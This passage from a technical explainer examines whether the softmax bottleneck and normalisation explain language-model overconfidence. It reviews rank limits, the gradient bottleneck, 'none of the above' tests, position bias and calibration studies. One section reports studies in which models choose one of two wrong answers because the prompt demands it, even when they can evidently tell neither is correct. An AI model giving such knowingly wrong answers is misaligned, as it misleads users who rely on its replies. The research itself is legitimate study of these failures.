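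The step in which the loss becomes the model's own entropy matters most for claim 3. A model's entropy is the average loss it would have if its probabilities were correct. An overconfident model's loss is higher than its entropy, because tokens it gives low probability occur more often than predicted. At the best fit the two are equal, so the rank limit alone causes no overconfidence by this measure. They are equal because even a hidden vector with very few dimensions can be scaled up or down, which scales the scores with it. If a model's loss is higher than its entropy, training or the earlier layers have failed to produce a good hidden vector for the context.

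The argument has two limits. It assumes that the model finds the best hidden vector for the true probabilities, but the model learns only from samples of text. It also applies to the distribution as a whole, so the highest probability can still be too high in some contexts, as in the last row of the table.

### Early attempts to remove the limit

Yang and colleagues proposed a mixture of softmaxes. The network computes several hidden vectors for each context, applies the output layer and the softmax to each, and takes a weighted average of the resulting probabilities. In the portrait example, one hidden vector could point towards "king" and another towards "woman". Averaging the two distributions equally gives each word a probability of nearly 50%.

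On a collection of news articles with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an ordinary model's table of log-probabilities had a rank of 400, the length of its hidden vector. With a mixture of 15 softmaxes, the rank was 9,981. As the rank rose, perplexity fell from 58.62 with three softmaxes to 55.97 with fifteen, but it was slightly higher with twenty. On a larger collection of about a billion words, the mixture reduced perplexity from 42.77 to 37.10.

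Yang and colleagues ran two controls to test whether rank explained the improvement. In the first, they averaged the hidden vectors before a single softmax, which adds similar complexity but leaves the rank limited. This gave about half of the improvement on the smaller news collection and none on a collection of Wikipedia articles. In the second, they tried the mixture on models that predict single characters, where the hidden vector is already long enough to avoid the rank limit, and found no improvement. Rank therefore seems to have mattered for these models, which were small recurrent networks from before the transformer became standard. The mixture also made training two to three times slower in most settings.

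The experiments measured prediction error, not calibration. Claim 3 would also be hard to test with a mixture, because averaging several distributions tends to flatten them whatever their rank, and this alone could make a mixture less overconfident than an ordinary model.

Other researchers looked for fixes that required less computation. Kanai, Fujiwara and colleagues proposed *Sigsoftmax* (2018), which multiplies each exponential by the sigmoid of the same logit before normalising. It needs no extra parameters and outperformed the ordinary softmax on language modelling. Ganea, Gelly and colleagues instead passed each logit through a learned increasing function in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019).

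Both methods can raise the rank of the table, but neither handles the portrait example. The logits of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "man" and "queen", so "king" and "woman" cannot both have higher logits than "man" and "queen". Applying an increasing function doesn't change this, because it preserves the order of the logits.

Sigsoftmax also breaks shift invariance, but in the wrong direction to help with claim 1. With logits of 3 and 2, the first token is 2.9 times as likely as the second, and with logits of −7 and −8 it is 7.4 times as likely. If low logits mean that both candidates are poor, sigsoftmax favors the first token more strongly in the case where the probabilities should be closer together.

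### Tokens that can never rank first

The rank limit can also prevent a token from ever being the most probable one. This happens when the token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

In the earlier example with token values of 1, 2 and 3, the middle token has this problem. Even if it is certain to come next, the model's best fit is a hidden value of zero, which gives each token a probability of one-third. So the rank limit again produces too little confidence, at least when the model finds the best fit.

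Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that no hidden vector could rank first. For each token, they first used a fast method to look for a hidden vector that would rank it first. If that failed, they used a slower method that either found one or proved that none existed. Only 13 models, all of them translation models, had any such tokens. These were mostly rare and noisy vocabulary entries that were unlikely to affect the translations. None of the seven language models had any.

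The hidden vectors in these models had between 256 and 1,024 entries, fewer than in most current language models. Grivas and colleagues also describe earlier work on small language models that gave too little probability to words inside the shape. That effect began to fade once the vectors had 200 entries.

### Errors in sampling and in late training

Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues used the softmax bottleneck to explain why models sometimes write nonsense when a program samples from their full distribution. Programs commonly discard tokens whose probability is below some threshold. According to *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), if the model gives a bad token more probability than a good one, no threshold can discard the bad token and keep the good one. But when the softmax bottleneck causes the error, a program can use the output layer's weights to identify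 which tokens the bottleneck could have affected.

The parallelogram shows how this is possible. If the model is at its best fit and gives "king" 49%, the true probability of "king" must be at least 40%, so it is safe to choose. Any of the other three words could have a true probability of zero. The method is meant to detect cases where the model gives probability to words that should have none, an error that makes the distribution too spread out.

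The softmax bottleneck has also been linked to a problem in training. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Godey, Villemonte de la Clergerie and Sagot of small language models whose performance stops improving or declines late in training. The decline can coincide with the models' vectors crowding into a narrow range of directions. The 2024 study suggested that the softmax bottleneck might make training unstable at that stage. This would make a small model worse, but we can't tell from this whether the model would become overconfident or underconfident.

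### Matching the most likely tokens

Confidence depends on the probability of the most likely token. Godey and Artzi proved that a hidden vector with two entries is enough to match that probability as closely as we like, in any context and for a vocabulary of any size.

For example, if the token vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, a hidden vector that points at a token makes that token the most probable. When the hidden vector has length zero, every token has an equal share of the probability. As it gets longer, the chosen token's probability rises towards one, passing through every value in between. The most likely token can never have less than an equal share.

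This proves only that it is possible. With 100,000 tokens on the circle, neighbouring vectors are so close together that giving one token a probability of 95% would take a hidden vector nearly 2 billion times as long as a token's vector. Hidden vectors in real models need far more than two entries, but they have thousands.

Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extended the question to the $m$ most likely tokens. They derived bounds showing that even an output layer with random weights can give accurate probabilities to all of them for rather large values of $m$, and supported these with tests on random and trained output layers. They also derived upper limits on the number of probabilities that any trained output layer can specify. They doubt that the softmax bottleneck significantly limits large language models.

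*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) gives an exact figure for a simpler case, in which $k$ tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. A suitable output layer can represent every such distribution if the hidden vector has at least $2k$ entries. Four entries are therefore enough for an even split between any two tokens, and 4,096 for an even split among any 2,048.

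This works only if the token vectors are arranged in a special way, and the "king" and "woman" example shows what happens when they are not. The researchers also proved a version that allows for small errors in the hidden vector and uses random token vectors. The required length is still proportional to $k$, but with a larger factor that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size divided by $k$.

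### Too much spread in small models

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the direction of the errors. They counted which words follow each pair of words in a collection of simple children's stories, then generated new training text from those counts. Because each word depended only on the previous two, they knew the true probabilities exactly. They trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on 100 million tokens of this text.

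For pairs of words that occurred equally often, the model's errors were larger when more words could follow the pair. It typically erred by giving some probability to words that never follow the pair, so its predictions had more entropy than the true distribution and were in that sense underconfident.

The dimension of the hidden vector was one of the causes. Increasing it clearly improved predictions where many words could follow and barely changed those where only one could. Increasing the model's overall capacity improved both by a similar amount. Sampling noise also contributed. Training the model on the true probabilities instead of one sampled word at a time improved predictions where many words could follow.

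Their theory gives another reason to expect models to spread probability too widely. Early in training, the gap between the logits of possible and impossible words grows at a rate proportional to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of possible words. If ten words can follow, the gap grows a tenth as fast as if only one can. If training stops early, the model will therefore give too much probability to impossible words, especially in ambiguous contexts.

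They found a similar pattern in a real language model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which also had larger errors in more ambiguous contexts. They measured these errors by treating the predictions of the 13-billion-parameter version as the truth. This comparison is less informative about confidence because it measures the size of the errors but not their direction, and because the larger model's predictions are also imperfect.

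### A low-rank fit to real text

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested whether real text needs a high-rank table. He used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and whose training data is public. He selected about 84,000 strings of varying length and frequency from this data and counted which tokens followed each string. These counts give the distribution that would minimise the training loss if the model could produce any distribution.

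He then fitted a table of logits to these distributions, with its rank set to 2,560, the length of the hidden vector in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The fitting procedure could freely set a vector of 2,560 numbers for each string and each token, without a transformer. The fit was much closer to the counted distributions than the predictions of any of the trained models were. The output layer was therefore not the main reason for the models' errors on these strings.

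Izzo acknowledges that the fit had to match only 84,000 distributions, while the models made about 300 billion predictions during training. A table of the same rank might fit much worse with more rows. He notes that the 84,000 strings occurred about 254 billion times in total, which makes the difference in scale smaller than it looks, but he leaves open whether the low-rank structure would persist in a larger sample.

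A good fit can also be expected when a string recurs because someone copied a longer passage. The same token follows the string each time, and even a short hidden vector can represent a distribution with only one possible token. Strings that many different tokens can follow are harder to fit. Izzo found that the trained models did poorly on frequent strings of this kind, which agrees with the findings of Zucchet and colleagues.

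*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) offers indirect support. The theorem of Yang and colleagues limits the rank only of a table of next-token predictions, but the 2025 paper found that larger tables, which cover longer sequences of future tokens, also have a low-dimensional structure. This suggests that low rank is partly a feature of what models learn and not just a restriction imposed by the output layer. However, the finding describes the models' predictions, which could be simpler than real language.

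### The gradient bottleneck

Godey and Artzi accept that models can represent good predictions despite the output layer's rank limit, but argue that the limit makes those predictions harder to learn.

During training, the loss pushes the correct token's logit up and each of the others down in proportion to its token's probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the gradient for these logits has 100,000 numbers. As the gradient passes backwards to the rest of the network, the output layer reduces it to a few thousand numbers, one for each entry of the hidden vector. Any part of the logit change that no hidden vector could produce is lost.

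The parallelogram shows how this works. Suppose all four words have a probability of 25% and the correct word is "king".

| | King | Woman | Man | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired change in logits | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Part the hidden vector can produce | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Part lost | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The correct word's score still rises, but the model lowers the score of "woman" too much and leaves the scores of "man" and "queen" unchanged. The lost part of the desired change is 58% as long as the whole desired change.

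Godey and Artzi measured the same quantity in the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 model families and found that the output layer suppressed 95% to 99% of the gradient's norm, or length. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the surviving part is 14% to 31% as long as the original gradient, not 1% to 5%. In the parallelogram, the surviving part is 82% as long as the original.

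Godey and Artzi (2026) explain in a later paper, *Copy-Paste Language Models*, that the output layer loses about as much of the gradient as a random matrix of the same shape would. The loss therefore depends mainly on the number of dimensions in the hidden vector relative to the size of the vocabulary. In principle, a well-chosen output layer could preserve more of the gradient, because a fairly small number of directions contain 50% to 70% of it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the surviving part of the gradient still raised the correct token's score, but more of its magnitude fell on unlikely tokens, where it acted like noise.

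The hidden vector still receives its exact gradient, which gives the direction that reduces the loss fastest among the changes the hidden vector can make. The output layer's weights also receive their full gradient. The measurement shows how much less a model can improve in one small step than it could if every logit could change freely.

To test whether this matters, Godey and Artzi trained eight language models of about 2 billion parameters, each on about 11 billion tokens. All eight had the same transformer, with hidden vectors of 4,096 entries, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. They differed only in the size to which the output layer first compressed the hidden vector, which ranged from 32 to 4,096 numbers.

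Every increase in this number lowered the loss. After 700 million tokens, the model with 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with 32, about 16 times as fast. Even going from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points. However, the experiment doesn't separate the two effects of rank, because compressing the hidden vector limits both what a model can represent and what it can learn.

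A second experiment separates them. Godey and Artzi invented a language, SpamLang, in which every text is one symbol repeated. A model only has to copy the previous symbol, and hidden vectors with two entries are enough to represent the solution. They trained a transformer with hidden vectors of 576 entries on 41 million tokens, varying the vocabulary from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols.

The model learned the small vocabularies easily and had increasing trouble with larger ones. With the largest, none of the learning rates tested worked properly, although each symbol appeared about 300 times on average. The sampled text repeated a symbol for a few steps and then switched to others. Since the model could represent the solution, the failure must have been in learning it. A larger vocabulary also gives the model more symbols to learn and fewer examples of each, so the experiment doesn't prove that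 the lost gradient is the only cause.

The later paper provides better evidence. Godey and Artzi added a second output path that copies an earlier token from the text. With it, the model learned SpamLang at every vocabulary size up to 512,000, where an ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy. The added path also sped up training on ordinary text in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers let the path make predictions but blocked its gradient from reaching the rest of the network. Models that predict single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than the hidden vector's dimension, did not benefit.

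### Does the rank limit cause overconfidence?

One result in the copying experiments does show clear overconfidence. Godey and Artzi gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. When the full sequence was 2,048 tokens long, the ordinary model's average loss on the repeated half was 13.8. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have produced a loss of 10.8. The entropy of the model's predictions cannot exceed 10.8, so its loss was at least 3 higher than its probabilities implied. It put substantial probability on wrong tokens and typically gave the correct one a probability of about one in a million.

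The rank limit doesn't explain this result well. At the best hidden vector, the loss would equal the model's entropy, and even a hidden vector of zero would have brought it down to 10.8. The earlier layers produced a bad hidden vector, probably because random tokens are very unlike the text the model was trained on. The model with the copying path predicted the repeated half almost perfectly, but that path gives it a direct way to do this task. The gradient bottleneck might have contributed indirectly by making copying harder to learn, but it doesn't explain why the model failed with high confidence instead of spreading its probability evenly.

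The rank limit also has little bearing on the tests that usually reveal overconfidence. Many of them, including the experiment with the dog's advice, ask a model to choose among four answers. A hidden vector with four or more entries can give the four answer letters any logits, unless one letter's vector is an exact linear combination of the others. Without such a dependence, the model could produce any probabilities among the answers, including 25% for each. If the vectors are nearly dependent, some combinations of logits need a very long hidden vector. An even split doesn't need one, because a hidden vector of zero gives every token the same logit.

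Post-training usually leaves the size of the output layer unchanged, so the rank limit cannot easily explain why base models tend to be better calibrated than the chat models built from them.

Claim 3 therefore has the weakest support of the three as an explanation of overconfidence. The rank limit is real, and the gradient bottleneck may well make training less efficient, but the known representation errors mostly spread probability too widely. The eight 2-billion-parameter models would allow a direct test, since they differ only in the rank of the output layer. Godey and Artzi compared the models' losses and benchmark scores. Comparing the calibration of versions with the same loss would show whether a lower rank makes a model more overconfident. The losses would have to match because the low-rank models also learned more slowly.

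## Confidence when no offered answer is right

Several research groups have removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions to see whether a model's confidence falls. It usually stays high, and the model chooses a wrong answer. Normalisation could cause this by hiding how poor the options are (claim 1). But the model might also be following an instruction to choose, or have mistaken a wrong option for the right one.

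Decision models are useful for studying the effect of normalisation. According to *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), they return a probability for each option on a list in a single pass, without writing any text. TypeSafe AI has not published the weights of its decision model, Jev, but some open versions are ordinary language models. A program reads these models' logits for the option letters and ignores every other token, so the probabilities of the listed options add up to one even if every option is bad.

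### Random options and plausible ones

Munot tested Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions on three tasks. In the first, the model picks the software tools that a request needs. In the second, it picks the passages that support the answer to a question. In the third, it reads the facts of a case and picks the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that the state violated.

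Some lists with no right choice contained random choices from elsewhere in the same dataset, and others contained only the question's original wrong choices. Munot gave the models lists with and without a "none of the above" option. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| Options in the list | Mean confidence without "none of the above" | How often models chose "none of the above" when they could |
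|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 0.74 to 0.79 | 93% to 98% |
| Random passages | 0.49 to 0.71 | 100% |
| The question's own wrong passages | 0.61 to 0.67 | 79% to 88% |
| The legal case's own wrong articles | 0.83 to 0.87 | 7% to 37% |

When given random passages, all three models chose "none of the above" practically every time. Without that option, they gave a single irrelevant passage an average probability of 0.49 to 0.71, so their confidence didn't reflect their ability to detect that no passage fitted.

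In the legal cases, the models usually picked an article even when "none of the above" was an option. This is probably because whoever brought each case believed the state had violated a particular article. That article may fit the facts well even if the court found no violation.

GPT-6 Luna Decisions can also refuse to answer, and its refusals are another sign that it detects a poor fit. It refused 46% of the lists of random choices, but only about 4% of the lists made from a question's own choices. When Munot sent one refused request again with a fitting passage or a "none of the above" option added, the model answered it. The confidence figures for this model cover only the lists it answered.

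The weakness seen in the legal cases also appears in medical exams. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) used an exam that included 162 questions whose right answer was to admit not knowing or being unable to answer. Jev picked that answer 10.5% of the time and GPT-6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI, picked it 8.6% of the time, so the failure is not limited to decision models.

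Ordinary calibration tests miss this problem if every question offers a right answer. On legal cases with exactly one violated article, the three decision models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.01 to 0.03. Suppose a model always has a confidence of 0.87 and is right 87% of the time when a right answer is offered. If one question in five offers no right answer, the model will be right only 70% of the time, and its ECE will be 0.17.

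### How a 4% option becomes an 80% option

Softmax normalization explains part of the high confidence. Suppose a model gives the right option 95%, the most likely wrong option 4%, and two others 0.5% each. If we delete the right option and the other logits stay the same, the most likely wrong option gets 4/5, or 80%. The original 4% was sensible, and it rises to 80% only because softmax divides by a smaller total.

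When a choice is deleted from a list, real decision models mostly keep the same odds between the remaining choices. Munot took lists with several right choices, deleted the one with the highest probability and sent the lists again. For Jev, the average probability of the second right tool rose from 0.11 to 0.71. In the lists where the remaining choices had held at least 0.1 in total, rescaling the old probabilities predicted an average of 0.77, and Jev gave 0.72. Across all models and tasks, the prediction was off by 0.01 to 0.13.

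A "none of the above" option can restore the missing information by setting a threshold, as an attention sink does. If this option's logit is always 0, it gets 3% of the probability when the other options have logits of 3, 2 and 1, but 99.9% when they have logits of −7, −8 and −9.

This doesn't prove that the decision models had low logits for every random passage. Adding an option changes the model's input, and a model may only consider the possibility that nothing fits when an option mentions it. To find out, someone would have to compare the raw logits for good and bad lists, but the companies that sell these models don't provide those logits.

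### Five copies of one right answer

Equally bad options should get equal shares of the probability, so if one gets more, something else must favor it. To look for a cause, Munot gave each model five identical copies of one right choice. The services reject exact duplicates, so each copy was named with a random ID, such as "7bg8". Munot sent every list in five orders so that each copy appeared once in each position, for a total of 25,695 lists per model.

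Each copy should get a probability of 0.20. The table shows the average difference in probability between the most and least probable copies, in percentage points, with the share of answers that chose the first copy in brackets.

| Model | Tools | Passages | Legal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 (36%) | 26 (66%) | 17 (10%) |
| Liquid d1 | 77 (98%) | 69 (98%) | 37 (97%) |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 79 (98%) | 75 (98%) | 51 (76%) |

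Identical copies provide the clearest known case of a meaningless difference becoming a large one, because they have the same content and can differ only in their names and their places in the list. In other experiments, the favoured option may have been slightly better, or a hint may have contained some information. The correct split between identical copies is also known exactly, and working it out requires no knowledge of tools or law.

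Position explains nearly all of the difference for Liquid d1, which chose the first copy in at least 97% of its answers, whichever copy came first. Jev was less consistent, favouring the first copy of a passage but choosing the last copy of a legal article 56% of the time.

If these probabilities come from an ordinary softmax, and one copy leads while the other four are tied, a gap of 17 points requires a logit lead of 0.7, and a gap of 79 points requires a lead of 3.0. The first copy's logit was therefore already substantially higher before the softmax was applied. Under Claim 2, that lead would come from a large scale applied to a tiny position effect, but the network could also have learned a large position effect directly. We can't tell which happened from the probabilities alone.

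Position matters much less when one option is clearly better. In a separate test, Munot placed the only right tool either first or tenth in a list of ten tools followed by "None". Moving the tool from first to tenth raised accuracy by 2 points for Jev and 4 for Liquid d1, but lowered accuracy by 13 points for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. This fits the softmax, in which a change to an option's score shifts its probability most near a tie. A bonus of 2.9 to the score of one of five tied options raises its probability from 20% to 82%, but an option that starts 8 behind a single rival still gets less than 1% with the same bonus.

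Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that changing the order of the options left Jev's overall accuracy stable. But *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that reordering the options caused substantially more of a model's right answers to become wrong than repeating the question in the same order did.

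The identical copies don't in themselves show overconfidence, because every copy is right. As with GPT-4.1's coin, a probability of 0.82 for the first copy may only describe which one the model would pick. But in a list with no right answer, the same position bonus could put one wrong option far ahead of the others. For Liquid d1, a bonus of the size seen with the tools would give the first of five equally bad options a probability of about 0.8, close to its mean confidence of 0.74 on random tools. For Jev, the bonus would give the first option only about a third, but its mean confidence on random tools was 0.78, so it must have scored some of those tools as less bad than others.

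### One list or several yes/no questions

Options in a list share a total probability of 1, whereas a yes/no question is about one option alone. Munot compared the two formats using the question "Who is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin?" and ten passages. One passage gave Rubin's date of birth and another gave Sharapova's, and both are needed to answer the question. When the passages were options in a list, Jev gave Rubin's a probability of 0.93 and Sharapova's 0.07. When Munot asked separately whether each passage supported the answer, Jev gave "yes" a probability of 0.31 for Rubin's, 0.14 for Sharapova's and no more than 0.05 for any other.

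Normalisation explains only part of the increase from 0.31 to 0.93. Dividing 0.31 by the total for the two passages gives 0.69, and including the other eight passages would lower it. The rest of the increase means Jev separated the passages more sharply in the list than in the separate questions. Liquid d1 did the same, with 0.16 and 0.07 in the separate questions and 0.94 and 0.06 in the list. This is a single example, and the scores depend on the wording. When Munot asked instead whether Rubin's passage had information that answers part of the question, Jev's "yes" rose to 0.63.

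According to *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), TypeSafe AI itself warns that the answer to a multiple-choice question is relative to the options offered, while the answer to a yes/no question is absolute. Li, He and Li compared the two formats on 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applied. Jev's probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average between the formats, and its three "yes" probabilities added up to 1.14 instead of 1. The formats therefore agree fairly well when exactly one listed answer is right.

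Asking a separate yes/no question about each option shows how well it fits, but the answers rank the options less accurately and are poorly calibrated. Munot checked how often models ranked every right option above every wrong one in examples with several right options. The models did this in 52% to 85% of the lists of options, but in 42% to 76% of the examples when Munot used yes/no questions. The probability of "yes" had an ECE of 0.08 to 0.18 after Munot excluded answers below 0.1, which were nearly all about wrong options. Comparing options seems to help a model rank them, even though it hides how well each one fits.

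Yes/no questions are even less reliable in some ordinary language models. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not apply. By first-token probability, the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs.

In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) argues that Jev's list probabilities leave out a hidden share for uncertainty. The evidence comes from 92 problems in which the probability of an event is known exactly. Jev's probability was off by an average of 0.08 when it answered a yes/no question about the event, and by 0.24 when it chose between "True" and "False".

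In Porcedda's model, Jev divides its probability among true, false and uncertain, then drops the uncertain share and rescales the rest. For example, if the shares are 0.400 for true, 0.233 for false and 0.367 for uncertain, the reported probability of "True" is 0.400/0.633, or 0.63. Reversing this calculation cut the average error from 0.24 to 0.12.

This is only indirect evidence for claim 1, because Porcedda inferred the uncertain share by fitting a curve, and nobody has observed it. The formula takes the whole share from "False", so the share can only raise the probability of "True". A simple preference for "True" would produce a similar curve, and so would a preference for the second option, since "True" comes second in Porcedda's sample question.

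### "None of the above" in ordinary language models

Researchers at Anthropic noticed the problem before decision models existed. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects. The largest models were well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration became much worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples didn't help.

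Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that a model can do well on an ordinary multiple-choice test by comparing the options, without knowing whether any of them is correct. But when they showed their largest model one proposed answer and asked whether it was true, its probabilities were well calibrated, except that it was overconfident near 0 and 1. The model could therefore judge single answers reasonably well and still avoid "none of the above".

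*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of 28 models on MMLU questions where "none of the above" makes sense as an option. The models reasoned in writing before they answered. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions. It fell to 35.0% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer, but only to 67.4% when it replaced a wrong one. The unfamiliar option therefore had little effect by itself. The researchers describe the fall as 30% to 50% across models, although individual models lost between 16 and 60 percentage points.

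In a version of the test without written reasoning, GPT-4o mini's average confidence was only 0.03 lower when "none of the above" was the right answer.

Accuracy fell much less in college mathematics (18%) than in business ethics (66%), though the paper's abstract gives 15% for mathematical reasoning and 48% for business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model works out the answer to a math problem before looking for it in the list, so it detects when the answer is missing. They suggest that in business ethics it has to compare the options, and the best one can look good enough.

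The wording of the option also affects how often a model chooses it. Llama 3 8B chose the right option 32% of the time when that option was worded "None of the above" and 13% of the time when it was worded "Answer not found". *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a model that learns to use a "none of these" option during training. That option is always worded the same way in the training data, so the model may not recognise other wordings.

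Models' confidence falls little when the right answer is removed from multiple-choice questions about videos. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer and added "none of the above". Eleven models had answered 52% to 69% of the original questions correctly, but they chose "none of the above" only 8% to 41% of the time. In the six models whose confidence the researchers plotted, the distributions before and after the change largely overlapped. For two versions of Google's Gemma 3, most confidence values were close to 1.0 both before and after.

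The models usually gave the new option a probability near zero, so it was rarely a close competitor to the wrong answer they chose. They were more likely to choose it when they had answered the original question correctly, with odds 2.7 to 5.5 times as high. Being able to answer the original question therefore helped them detect that the right answer was missing, but in most cases they still picked another option.

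### Choosing because the instructions require it

A model may detect that every option is wrong and still choose one because the prompt demands it. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, that's not an option*. They gave models simple sums such as 0 + 0 with only two wrong answers to choose from and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". A model scored a point if it replied that neither option was right or gave the correct answer.

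GPT-4o got every sum right when one of the two options was correct, but it never objected when both were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected to two wrong options in 0.1% of cases, which rose to 99% when the prompt mentioned that the answer might be missing. Claude clearly could do the sums, so it didn't choose wrong options because of arithmetic mistakes.

An even clearer test replaced the numeric options with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one every time, while Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math-7B always rejected the options. GPT-4o mini is very unlikely to have mistaken a noun for the answer to a sum.

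Góral and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. The table shows how often each model objected when the prompt contained no hint that the correct answer might be missing.

| Model | Base | After instruction training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99% | Not tested | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | Not tested | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80% | Not tested | 39% |
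| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92% | 12% | 100% |

Post-training lowered the score in the three Qwen models. In DeepSeekMath, training on instructions lowered it and training on human preferences then restored it. The pattern isn't universal, since the base version of Qwen2.5-14B did no better than the post-trained one on MMLU questions. The scoring may also favour base models, because a base model that ignores the required format and writes the sum earns a point. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model breaks the instruction as well as its judgement.

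Removing the instruction raised the scores of the four models the researchers tested this way, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised them much more. People also tend to obey instructions. Fifty volunteers who took a similar test noticed, on average, two out of three questions that had no right answer, and 14 noticed none.

### Accepting wrong options

Other results suggest that models make mistakes about the options themselves. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024, *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*) used only questions that a model answered correctly whatever the order of the options, so position can't explain their results. When they replaced the right answer with "none of the above", seven models chose that option in 17% to 60% of the MMLU questions.

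They then asked the models about each option separately. The models accepted 70% to 97% of the right options but rejected only 42% to 73% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right options and 58% of the wrong ones, even though it always chose the right one from the list. The researchers conclude that a model may choose the least incorrect option without rejecting the others as wrong.

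Each question contained only one option, so a list can't have caused these false acceptances. The softmax still divided the probability between "yes" and "no", but "no" was always available. A general tendency to answer "yes" probably explains some of the false acceptances. Even so, these models couldn't reliably tell that an option was wrong when they saw it on its own, so adding up their support for each option would not reliably reveal that a list had no right answer.

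Wang, Zhao and colleagues also report that the models' probability of "yes" for the most convincing wrong option was 84% to 99% of that for the right one. This comparison includes only wrong options that the model had accepted, so it overstates how close the probabilities for right and wrong options were.

### Telling the explanations apart

The contrast between Munot's random and plausible options is the best evidence for separating the explanations, because the models, the softmax and the "none of the above" option were the same in both cases. When the models chose a wrong legal article, the most likely explanation is that they misclassified it as violated when the court had not found a violation. Following instructions doesn't explain the error, because the instructions allowed the models to reject every article. The closed list doesn't explain it either, because it included a correct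 option. Nor does a general bias against "none of the above", since the same models chose it for 93% to 100% of the random lists.

The random lists, by contrast, give the strongest support for claim 1 in these experiments. The models rejected nearly all of these lists when "none of the above" was offered, so they had not mistaken the random options for right ones. Without it, they were confident because they had to divide all the probability among bad options, although a position bonus or a slight difference in relevance still had to put one option ahead.

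Part of the contrast may come from the subject, because the legal cases differ from the other tasks in more than how plausible their options are. The comparison is fairer for the passages, where replacing random wrong options with the question's own lowered the use of "none of the above" from 100% to between 79% and 88%. The video study found a similar pattern. Its questions about the order and timing of events had wrong options closer in meaning to the missing answer, and most of the open models chose "none of the above" even less often on these questions.

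A decision model must choose from the list it is given, so when it picks a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether the cause is normalisation over that list or training to follow instructions. An ordinary language model can always output other tokens, including the first token of "Neither". When GPT-4o answers "A" to a sum with two wrong options, the reason is that training has led the network to give "A" a higher logit than any objection, not that softmax prevented it from outputting one.

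Training can also change this behaviour without changing the softmax. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of right and wrong responses that included "none of the above" questions. Its accuracy when that option was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%. But when "none of the above" was a wrong option, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. The model had partly learned to choose the option more often, whether or not it was right.

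## How far models move on weak evidence

The second behaviour to explain is overreaction, a change in a model's probabilities that is larger than the evidence justifies. According to Claim 2, the cause is a score scale that is too large. In experiments, however, some models changed their probabilities too much and others too little, and one model did both, depending on whether it could see its earlier answer.

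### Measuring a reaction against Bayes' rule

Suppose urn A holds 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, and urn B holds 40 red and 60 blue. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn and draws a red ball from it. Before the draw, the probability of urn A was 50%. Bayes' rule gives the probability after it:

$$P(A \mid \text{red}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.6$$

A model that answers 80% has overreacted, and one that answers 55% has underreacted.

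In log-odds, Bayes' rule becomes a simple addition:

$$\log\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \log\frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The last term is the weight of the evidence $E$. The red ball's weight is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Moving from 50% to 80% requires a weight of 1.39, so the overreacting model gave the ball 3.4 times its proper weight. The underreacting model gave it about half its proper weight.

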